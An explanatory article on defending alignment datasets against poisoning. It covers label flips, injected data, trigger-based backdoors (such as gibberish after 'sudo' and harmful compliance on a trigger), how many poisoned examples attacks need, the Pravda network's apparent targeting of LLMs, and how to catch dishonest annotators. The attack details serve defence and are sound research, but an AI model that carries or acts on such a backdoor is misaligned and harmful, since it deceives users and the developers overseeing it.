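# Defending alignment datasets against deliberate tampering

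## What is a curation pipeline for alignment data, and where can it be tampered with?

A large language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it does not consistently answer questions helpfully or refuse requests for help with a crime. Developers teach it to do both in a second stage, called alignment, using a far smaller body of material that people have chosen for the purpose. This alignment data consists of example answers to imitate and judgements about which of two answers is better.

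A curation pipeline is the series of steps a developer uses to collect, label, screen and weight alignment data and release it for training. Many people handle the data, and some of them may be hostile to the developer. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves.

### One preference pair, from prompt to training

Suppose someone asks a chat service, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" In the collection stage, the developer picks this question out of the logs as a prompt, and a model writes two answers. Answer A warns that ibuprofen can weaken several common blood pressure drugs and, with some of them, strain the kidneys, and it recommends asking a pharmacist. Answer B says ibuprofen is fine because it needs no prescription.

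At the annotation step, a person reads both answers and marks A as the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the label together make a preference pair. The label does not always come from a person hired to compare answers. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) test their methods on three public datasets with different sources of labels. Stanford Human Preferences infers its labels from Reddit votes, so anyone with a Reddit account could in effect be an annotator. Paid crowdworkers labelled HH-RLHF, and a language model scored the answers in UltraFeedback.

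Next, the developer screens the data by removing duplicates, garbled text and personal details. The developer may also send some pairs to a second annotator or mix in test questions with known answers to check that annotators are paying attention. Weighting then sets how much each pair counts, for instance by showing medical pairs to the model three times and small talk once. At release, the developer freezes a version of the dataset and trains on it or publishes it on a hosting site. Other developers can collect published data for their own pipelines, so a bad pair can spread far beyond the pipeline where it entered.

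### How training uses the pair

Supervised fine-tuning uses a prompt with one good answer, here A, rather than a comparison between answers. It adjusts the model's parameters to make each successive word of that answer more probable. Tampering with the answer therefore directly changes what the model learns to imitate.

Comparisons need a rule that turns "A is better than B" into a number, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

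$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}}, \qquad r_w = r^*(x, y_w), \quad r_l = r^*(x, y_l)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred, and $y_l$ is the other answer. The reward $r^*(x,y)$ is a hidden score for how good answer $y$ is for prompt $x$, and $P$ is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$. If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has a reward of 1, the formula gives $e^2/(e^2+e^1) \approx 0.73$, so about 73 annotators in 100 would choose A. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference between the rewards matters.

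Nobody can observe $r^*$, so developers estimate it with a reward model, a second model trained on many preference pairs to assign scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The language model then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write ones that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. A tampered pair affects the language model indirectly by distorting the reward model, which then scores answers that no annotator has seen.

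Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma \big( \beta \, [\, g(x, y_w) - g(x, y_l) \,] \big) \Big], \qquad g(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is fixed and is commonly a copy of the model from before this stage. The gain $g(x, y)$ is positive when the model in training gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives a lower one. The parameter $\beta > 0$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.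 $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

Whole answers have very small probabilities, so it is easier to work with their logarithms. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −40 to A and −38 to B, so B, the bad answer, starts out more likely. Partway through training, the model assigns −37 to A and −40 to B. A has gained 3 and B has lost 2, so the margin is 5. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives a scaled margin of 0.5, and $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, for a loss of 0.47. Reversing the label changes the scaled margin to −0.5, so $\sigma$ gives 0.38 and the loss rises to 0.97. Training will then reduce the loss by making B more likely and A less likely.

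The slope of the loss determines how strongly the pair pushes the margin. The correct label pushes it up with a strength of 0.38, and the reversed label pushes it down with a strength of 0.62. These two strengths sum to 1 at every stage of training. Yang and colleagues build on a version of this fact for log-linear policies, which are simplified models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. In these models, reversing one label shifts that pair's gradient, its contribution to the next parameter update, by a vector that stays the same throughout training. In a full neural network, the features change during training, so the vector changes too. But the reversed label still pushes much harder once the model has learned a pair well. At a scaled margin of 3, for example, the correct label pushes with a strength of only 0.05 and the reversed label with 0.95.

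### Kinds of tampering, and who is placed to do it

A label flip reverses the label of an existing pair without changing the text, so a filter that checks only the two answers cannot detect it. Yang and colleagues consider this attack plausible in practice because it does not require many new pairs. Injection adds fabricated examples and leaves the honest data unchanged, but the fabricated examples have to resemble the honest ones to go unnoticed. An attacker can also edit existing text. In the ibuprofen pair, deleting the sentence about kidneys from answer A would leave the label correct, since A would still be better than B, but the model would learn to prefer an answer without the warning.

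Any of these can produce a backdoor, which is behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The trade publication ExecutiveGov describes a joint experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic in which 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish when its input contained the word "sudo". Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

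| Stage | Tampering that can enter | Who is placed to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Injected prompts, answers or web pages; edits to source text | Outside contributor, contractor |
| Annotation | Label flips; bad example answers | Annotator, contractor, labelling platform |
| Screening | Exemptions for tampered items; removal of honest ones | Contractor, insider |
| Weighting | Extra weight on tampered items | Insider |
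| Release | Edits to the files after the last check | Hosting platform, insider |

The five positions differ mostly in reach. An outside contributor needs only an account or a web page but cannot control what passes screening. An annotator controls labels, but only for the pairs in their own queue. An adversarial annotator, which may be a person, an account or a program, gives false labels on purpose; many other annotators cheat just to get paid and have no interest in the model. A contractor supplies hundreds of annotators and may also run the quality checks on them, which gives it control of both the labels and the evidence about them. The platform that stores the files can alter them after all reviews are finished. An insider, an employee of the developer with access to the pipeline, may not need to alter any records, because a screening rule that removes most honest pairs on some subject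 leaves the tampered ones in the majority. Anyone who steals a password gets the same access as the account's owner.

### Why chosen errors do more damage than random ones

Preference datasets contain wrong labels even without an attacker, because annotators misread, get tired, or don't know enough about the subject, such as blood pressure drugs. Yang and colleagues distinguish this noise from tampering, in which an attacker chooses which labels to flip.

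Suppose a dataset of a million pairs includes answers that mention one brand of painkiller, and the mention has nothing to do with an answer's quality. The brand appears equally often in winning and losing answers, so honest training doesn't teach the model to favour or avoid it. Suppose also that each flip of a pair involving the brand moves the model one unit towards it or away from it. A hundred accidental flips mostly offset each other, and the typical net movement is about 10 units, the square root of 100, in an unpredictable direction. An attacker who flips 100 pairs, choosing only those in which the brand lost, moves the model the full 100 units towards the brand. It would typically take something like 10,000 accidental flips to move the model that far.

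Random flips cancel only partially, because they consistently dilute whatever preference the honest labels express. If 73 percent of annotators would choose A, and a tenth of all labels are reversed at random, the recorded share falls to about 68 percent, which is still a majority for A. As long as the flip rate is the same everywhere and below one half, the preferred answer stays ahead on average, and collecting more data makes up for the noise.

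Attackers can concentrate flipped labels on one subject instead of spreading them evenly. If the million pairs include 150 about ibuprofen, flipping the labels on 100 of them makes two thirds of the labels on that subject wrong, but raises the error rate of the whole dataset by only a hundredth of a percentage point. An audit that measures only overall label quality would miss the tampering.

Honest errors can also skew labels in one direction, for example when most annotators prefer long answers or share a mistaken belief about medicine. A consistent skew is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove malice.

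Anyone who builds a filter for tampered examples should report two rates. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of tampered examples that the filter flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean examples that it flags. A detection rate means little on its own, because a filter that flags everything scores 100 percent. Even together, the two rates don't determine what share of the flagged examples are tampered, because that also depends on how rare tampering is. For example, if 100 out of 100,000 pairs are tampered, a filter with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent flags 90 tampered pairs and 4,995 clean ones. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the flagged pairs are tampered, and the 10 tampered pairs that the filter misses go on to training.

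### The Pravda network

One well-documented case from outside the laboratory concerns collection, the step most open to strangers. It involves web text of the kind used for pretraining, which comes earlier in the pipeline than preference pairs.

VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, gave the first detailed account in *Portal Kombat* (2024). The report described at least 193 linked websites that copied pro-Russian material from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official sites. Five of them, which used the name "pravda" and targeted Western countries, published 152,464 articles in less than three months of 2023. They had few readers, averaging about 31,000 visits each that November. VIGINUM found that the sites used search engine optimization and that a Wikipedia article linked to the French site, but it judged that the intended audience was human readers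 in countries that support Ukraine.

A year later, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) suggested that the intended audience was machines. The Washington group based this on how poorly the sites served people, with no search function and scrolling that often failed. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, and the median Telegram channel had eight subscribers. Yet the network published more than 3.6 million articles a year, a figure the group extrapolated from ten sites over 48 hours. The group concluded that the most likely intended readers were web crawlers and the builders of language models, and named the technique "LLM grooming". It also offered two other possible motives, saturating the web and exploiting people's tendency to believe what they see repeatedly, and acknowledged that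 all three could apply at once. It noted that outsiders don't know whether model developers remove duplicates, which would eliminate much of this material.

More direct evidence of such an aim comes from a talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living there. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, quote him as telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The quote is evidence that the ambition existed, but not of who set the network's purpose. Their audit for the ratings company NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. The audit covered 15 false stories, according to The Decoder. Sadeghi and Blachez write of infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which differs from training data. A chatbot that searches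 the web can repeat a page it has just found, and a developer can stop that by blocking the site.

Later audits got very different numbers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 prompts to four chatbots from two countries and collected 416 answers. Five percent supported the false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, nearly always on questions so narrow that no reputable outlet had covered them. They fault the NewsGuard audit for using obscure prompts and for counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation, and they attribute their own results to gaps in reliable coverage. The Global Disinformation Index went looking for such gaps, and its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about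 seven answers out of ten. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Gaps in coverage don't rule out grooming, since a flood of articles has most effect where nobody else has written anything, and Alyukov and colleagues allow that someone may create a gap artificially. These chatbots could search the web, so none of the percentages measures what got into training data.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) comes closest to addressing that question. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) calls the archive foundational for training most language models. By November 2025 it held roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda items, up from 37 a year earlier. The material has therefore reached a source that developers use, but this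 doesn't show that any developer kept it, because they filter and deduplicate what they take.

To test whether archived text ends up in a model's training data, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without alignment training, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model completed the rest. The test could not work for Pravda because most of its output postdates the model's December 2023 cutoff. Common Crawl had archived a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT at least 17 times, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. The test failed for a site from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, even though nearly 10,000 of the site's pages had been archived. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived text does not always enter the training data. That is likely true, but the failure does not prove it, because a model can also learn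 from text it cannot recite.

The report's evidence on Pravda therefore does not establish its claim that training data "has already been compromised". The RT article shows that state propaganda has entered one model's training data. The evidence on the Pravda network shows that it publishes a large volume of material, that chatbots retrieve this material, and that some of it has reached a public archive. The network's intent to reach language models is plausible but inferred.

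Some developers act on the risk without waiting for proof. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports filtering Russian-language text especially strictly because of propaganda. It acknowledges that some contamination probably remains and that the filter may have removed forums where ordinary Russians talk to each other.

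## How much tampered data does it take to change a model?

For backdoors, the number of tampered examples seems to matter much more than their share of the training data, and a few hundred can be enough. Researchers have usually measured data poisoning as a share, which makes large models look safe because even a tenth of a percent of an enormous dataset is a lot of text for an attacker to plant. Changes other than backdoors do get harder to make as the amount of clean data grows.

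### A near-constant number of documents

The main evidence for a fixed number is the joint experiment with 250 documents mentioned above. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger, and they ran each of the 24 combinations three times.

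The researchers then gave the models 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of 50 with the trigger meant visibly damaged text. With 250 tampered documents in the training data, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents never produced a working backdoor.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, which has 13 billion parameters. Earlier work on pretraining had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1 percent of the data. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times what the attack needed.

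The number of poisoned documents needed is only nearly constant across model sizes. In the training curves in Anthropic's summary of the study, 250 documents affected the smallest model later and about half as strongly as the others, and the results for different sizes became hard to tell apart only at 500. The curves also show that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models picked up the backdoor abruptly, after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The attack with 100 documents therefore failed only narrowly, and a defender shouldn't treat 100 as a safe level.

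Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had read. However, when they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single parameter update, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor, perhaps because learning it takes a certain number of separate updates.

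Anthropic stresses that these backdoors were simple and low-stakes. It is unclear whether the pattern holds above 13 billion parameters or for harder behaviours such as writing insecure code. The team also didn't put its pretrained models through realistic alignment training, which might remove the backdoor. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia, and the rate depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread out.

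### Fine-tuning on a few dozen poisoned examples

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to alignment. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack required. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. For the German backdoor, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 percent at every dataset size.

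They also searched for a formula that fits the results. For Llama it was

$$S = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

where $S$ is the success rate, $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 50 percent, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundred times more data costs the attacker three extra examples. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so nobody should extrapolate far from it.

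Ordinary training choices made a bigger difference than dataset size. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the success rate almost to zero.

### Tampered preference pairs

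Early studies of attacks on preference data reported how much they tampered with as a percentage. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) describe two of these attacks in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) injected data, while RankPoison (Wang and colleagues) flipped labels. RankPoison used the reward model to affect a language model trained with the widely used reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization). Pathmanathan and colleagues later reported in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025) that tampering with 0.5 percent of the pairs was enough to affect DPO, which they found more vulnerable than PPO.

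Those studies covered few models, and later work shows that the result depends heavily on the model. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained 22 models with DPO on tampered data. In one attack, they altered 3 percent of the HH-RLHF pairs to make the model name a brand or a political subject when a trigger appeared. Averaged over four such targets, the share of answers naming the target rose by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5 9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5 14B. The increase also depended on the target. In Llama 2 7B, it was 96 percentage points for Trump but only 4 for Tesla. A second attack, which altered 5 percent of the UltraFeedback pairs, reduced helpfulness much more than honesty.

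Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share of HH-RLHF from 0.01 to 5 percent and fitted a log-linear relationship:

$$\log f = a\,r + b$$

$f$ is how often the model names the target, and $r$ is the share of pairs that are poisoned. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, the estimates are $a = 143.37$ and $b = -7.41$. With natural logarithms, the formula gives a frequency of 0.25 percent when 1 percent of the pairs are poisoned, 4.5 percent at 3 percent, and 79 percent at 5 percent.

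They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially. Their formula suggests the opposite for this case, since nearly all of the effect arrives in the last two percentage points. The formula is also only a rough description, because for the same model and Trump it gives an impossible frequency of well above 100 percent at a 3 percent share. Their chart has logarithmic scales on both axes, where a straight line would mean a power law, not the formula they fitted.

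Changing only the trigger phrase raised the effect on Llama 3 8B from about 6 points to about 97. Phrases that looked out of place tended to work best, which may make them easier to spot. Models can respond to triggers that were not in the training data. After training on pairs in which the years 2024 and 2025 were the trigger, models also misbehaved when the prompt gave the year as 2026 or 2027, even though a search of the dataset for those later years would have found nothing.

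### Poisoning at more than one stage

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that later training undoes tampering at an earlier stage, provided the later data is clean. They first applied supervised fine-tuning to Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models, using a dataset that included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2 percent of the refusals, or 90 examples, created a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time. Training on clean data with either DPO or PPO then reduced its success rate almost to zero.

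The backdoor could return if the attacker also poisoned the preference data. In Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning up to 4 percent of the refusals had no effect after DPO on clean preference data, while poisoning 1.5 percent of the preference pairs alone gave a 92.8 percent success rate. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the refusals and 1 percent of the pairs raised it to 100 percent. Sanderson and colleagues treat this as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5 percent, but adding the two percentages is questionable because they refer to different datasets. Poisoning about 22 refusals helped the attacker slightly more than poisoning another 0.5 percent of the preference pairs.

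Combining the two kinds of poisoning mattered more with PPO. Poisoning either the refusals or 5 percent of the reward model's pairs achieved almost nothing alone, but doing both succeeded in the larger models. Sanderson and colleagues infer that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it. An extra stage of clean DPO between the two poisoned stages suppressed the backdoor enough that the poisoned reward model could no longer revive it.

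Sanderson and colleagues found that DPO poisoning alone reached full success only at 2 percent, which looks less alarming than the 0.5 percent that Pathmanathan and colleagues reported. But Sanderson and colleagues chose the pairs at random, and an attacker who picks the most influential pairs could need fewer.

### Do larger models resist better?

A model's size doesn't reliably protect it. Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of tampered documents at every model size, and they cite earlier experiments by Bowen and colleagues in which larger models were more susceptible. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the effect in the Qwen-2.5 family rose from 8 points at half a billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model was more resistant. Sanderson and colleagues found that Qwen3 1.7B, their smallest model, resisted the combined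 attack on PPO that succeeded in larger ones. A small model may fail to retain the backdoor, but relying on that would mean giving up a larger model's other capabilities.

### Lower bounds from theory

Theorists can calculate how much tampering an attack needs, at least in simplified models. Nika and colleagues consider an attacker who adds preference pairs to a dataset to make the trained model follow a chosen policy, which specifies how likely the model is to give each answer to each prompt. They assume that the attacker knows everything about the training and can construct a pair with almost any combination of features. Even so, the number of pairs the attacker must add can grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset, according to the summary of their result in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026).

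When a model already follows the attacker's policy, each honest pair that disagrees with the policy pushes the model away from it. Each pair the attacker adds can push back only with limited strength. If there are twice as many honest pairs of the same kind, the attacker therefore needs to add twice as many pairs to keep the model on the policy.

Nika and colleagues found that when the attacker's policy is far from the reference model, DPO tends to stay closer to the reference than reinforcement learning does. Pathmanathan and colleagues, however, found DPO more vulnerable than reinforcement learning. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Nika's theory concerns a complete policy in a simplified model, while Pathmanathan's experiments measured particular harmful behaviours in neural networks.

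For label flips, Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound from the property described earlier: in log-linear DPO, reversing a label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. Let $g$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target, which measures how strongly the honest data pushes a model away from that target. The flips have to cancel $g$. In their setup the features have a length of at most 1, so the two answers in a pair differ by at most 2, and one flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$. The number of flips $F$ must therefore satisfy

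$$F \ge \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

where $\lVert g \rVert$ is the length of $g$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lVert g \rVert = 20$, each flip contributes at most 0.2, and the attacker needs at least $20/0.2 = 100$ flips. An attacker who will accept a remaining gradient of length 2 needs at least 90.

An actual attack may need far more, or be impossible, because the available flips may point in the wrong directions. Yang and colleagues give a second test that takes direction into account. No attack with $K$ flips can succeed exactly if

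$$\lVert g \rVert^2 > B^2\,\bigl(K + \mu K (K-1)\bigr)$$

where $B$ is the largest shift from a single flip and $\mu$, between 0 and 1, is the greatest similarity in direction between any two of the shifts. Keep $\lVert g \rVert = 20$ and $B = 0.2$. If $\mu$ is 0.1, the test rules out every attack with fewer than 312 flips. If $\mu$ is 1, it gives the original 100. Because $\mu$ is a maximum, one near-duplicate pair in a dataset is enough to bring it close to 1, so removing duplicates would make the guarantee more useful.

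Lowering $\beta$ doesn't necessarily force an attacker to flip more pairs. Yang and colleagues note that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip when $g$ is fixed. But the gradients of the untampered pairs also contain the factor $\beta$, so those pairs counteract the flips less too. The bound requires a specific target and doesn't carry over directly to a full neural network. Yang and colleagues' tests on real data used at most 401 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences.

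### Why a count in some cases and a share in others

A likely explanation is that clean data resists tampering only where it teaches the model something different about the same inputs. Clean documents almost never contain the attacker's trigger, so training on ten times as many gives a model little more evidence about what should follow it. But an attacker who wants a model to recommend one painkiller in every answer has to outweigh the clean pairs about painkillers, and a larger dataset usually has more of those.

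The lower bound supports this reading, although Yang and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. At the end of clean training, the pushes from all the pairs balance and the gradient is zero. Moving the model from there to the attacker's target changes only the pushes from pairs that bear on the difference between the two models. Suppose 1,000 such pairs each add 0.02 to $\lVert g \rVert$ in the same direction. Then $\lVert g \rVert$ is 20, and the attacker needs at least 100 flips. With 2,000 such pairs, the minimum is 200, which is still 10 percent of them. Adding a million pairs about unrelated subjects to the original 1,000 leaves the minimum at 100.

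The same reasoning suggests that label flips alone can't install a backdoor if the trigger appears nowhere in the dataset, because no existing pair would teach the model anything about the trigger. The attacker would have to inject new pairs or edit existing prompts, which leaves text that a filter could find.

The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't really test it. In the fine-tuning runs on harmful requests, Souly and colleagues always included one honest refusal for each poisoned example. They increased the ordinary, harmless instruction data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but the honest examples relevant to the planted behaviour never outnumbered the poisoned ones.

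They came closest to a test when they took GPT-3.5 Turbo models with the German backdoor and trained them further on German questions with English answers. These examples didn't contain the trigger but trained the models not to reply in German. About 100 of them cut the backdoor's success to below 30 percent, although the models had learned it from 90 or 180 poisoned examples. Relevant clean data therefore seems to weaken a backdoor far more than unrelated clean data does. However, training order confounds the comparison, because these examples came after the poisoned ones, and ordinary data in that position also weakens a backdoor.

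Some evidence fits less neatly with the idea that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. When Souly and colleagues placed the poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning, the attack needed more of them after 10,000 harmless examples than after 1,000, and they have no good explanation for this. Phantom Transfer, an attack that a later section covers, depends on the poisoned share. The log-linear result from Fu and colleagues can't show whether the number or the share matters, because they varied the share within one dataset, so both rose together.

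This explanation remains an inference until someone tests it directly. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned examples fixed and gradually add clean examples that pair the trigger with a normal answer. If the explanation is right, the attack should fail once there are enough clean examples, regardless of how much unrelated data is in the dataset.

### How much tampering to plan for

For backdoors, a developer should limit the number of tampered examples rather than the percentage. A limit of 0.1 percent would allow 1,000 tampered examples in a dataset of a million, more than ten times as many as GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn the German backdoor.

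Defenders can start by estimating how many examples each outside source could supply. A contractor who writes 2,000 of a million example answers controls only 0.2 percent of the data, but could still plant 2,000 poisoned answers. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by their access to training data, and that someone who can get one web page included could make the page longer. Limits on web text should therefore count tokens as well as documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens. That would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset, which is more than a thousand times the share that affected the 13-billion-parameter model.

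The developer can then work out how good a filter has to be. If an outsider can place 1,000 tampered documents, a filter that catches 90 percent leaves 100, which narrowly failed in pretraining, while one that catches 75 percent leaves 250, which succeeded at every model size. An attacker who expects the filter will send more documents, so the detection rate gives little assurance unless the developer also caps how much any one source can contribute.

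For attacks on general behaviour, the developer should instead estimate what share of the honest data on a subject an attacker could outweigh. For the 150 ibuprofen pairs in the earlier example, that might take a few dozen flips, whatever the size of the whole dataset. For a short list of feared behaviours, the developer could also compute the lower bound in a log-linear approximation of the model, which gives a rough minimum for each behaviour. Where that minimum is low, the developer should check the labels on that subject by hand or collect more of them.

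Sanderson and colleagues combined two attacks that each looked harmless alone, so the limits on tampered data for separate training stages can't be set independently. Whoever sets the limit for supervised fine-tuning has to assume that some of the preference data has been tampered with too.

Published thresholds also depend on the learning rate, the order of the data and the model, so a developer would do better to measure its own. It could plant a harmless backdoor in a test copy of the pipeline, increase the number of planted examples until the final model learns it, and repeat this whenever the training recipe changes. The developer's limit on tampered examples should be well below the number at which the test backdoor first works, because a real attacker may choose a more effective trigger. The jump from 6 points to 97 in Fu and colleagues' tests shows how much the choice of trigger can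 matter.

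## Can malicious annotators be identified?

A developer can usually find annotators who answer at random or lie about everything. An annotator who labels most items honestly and lies about only one subject is much harder to find. On that subject, their labels can look exactly like those of an honest person with an unusual opinion.

A single malicious annotator might be enough to poison a dataset. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped 0.3 percent of the labels in a safety dataset for a 7-billion-parameter model, and their attack succeeded nearly every time. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that would be 300 labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 labels a week as an illustrative output for one annotator, so 300 would take less than two working days. A real annotator would probably need to flip more,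 since they can't pick the most useful pairs from the whole dataset.

### What is known about dishonest annotators

Wu and colleagues write that an attacker can corrupt labels by opening fake accounts, putting malware on a real user's device, taking a job through a crowdsourcing platform or an outsourcing firm, or paying existing annotators to lie. Each method requires money or effort for every account, which limits how many labels the attacker can corrupt.

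Some crowd workers cheat. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) describes workers who give every item the same label, or who answer the first few items carefully and the rest at random, and cites field evidence of similar behaviour. It also cites studies of organised manipulation on public rating sites. Users of the link-sharing site Digg promoted advertisements and phishing articles, and groups of Amazon reviewers worked together to target products.

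There is less evidence about alignment data. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, quote an anonymous Reddit user who had worked for the labelling platform Outlier and said that "people tried to cheat and scam the system". That is one person's account, and it describes cheating for pay. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, saw no sign of adversarial labelling in any dataset they had collected, but those datasets covered word meanings, which few people have a motive to falsify. The main reasons to expect sabotage of preference data are therefore that annotators have the opportunity and that people have tampered with public ratings.

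Public model-comparison sites resemble those rating sites. Visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Hiding the names gives limited protection because a voter may recognise a model's style. Suppose a model has won half of 5,000 comparisons against opponents of equal strength. Another 500 fraudulent wins would raise its win rate to 54.5 percent and its rating by about 32 points on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A developer who trains on such votes trains on the fraudulent ones as well as the honest ones. The Reddit votes used to build the Stanford Human Preferences dataset carry the same risk.

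### Questions with known answers

The simplest check is to mix in items whose correct answer the developer already knows, often called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that these questions need a clear answer, since an annotator who "fails" a close call may just disagree. The questions also need to look like ordinary items, or annotators will be careful only when they notice a test. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred questions, because annotators can more easily game a small set.

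A reward model can be used to find candidates by selecting the pairs on which it is most confident. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model agreed with the human label for more than 90 percent of the pairs in its most confident tenth. Human experts can then check the selected pairs.

An experiment with 90 annotators on the research platform Prolific compared disguised test questions with obvious ones that told people which option to click. People who answered all the test questions correctly also labelled the other items more accurately. This difference was larger with the disguised questions, so they were better at revealing careless work.

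Sabotage is harder to catch with known-answer questions. Suppose an annotator lies on a random 2 percent of items and otherwise makes no mistakes. They would answer 50 of these questions correctly with probability $0.98^{50}$, or 36 percent. Catching them 95 percent of the time would take 149 questions.

Honest mistakes make the test weaker still. If careful annotators get 5 percent of the questions wrong, only 8 percent of them would answer all 50 correctly, so the developer has to tolerate some errors. Allowing up to five errors lets 96 percent of honest annotators pass, but it also lets through about 87 percent of annotators who make honest mistakes at the same rate and deliberately answer another 2 percent of items wrongly.

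An annotator who lies about only one topic will pass a screening test that has no questions on that topic. Such gaps are likely, because choosing the pairs with the clearest answers tends to leave out contested subjects. Using a reward model to choose the pairs adds another risk, because a model trained on tampered data may be confidently wrong about the subject the attacker is targeting.

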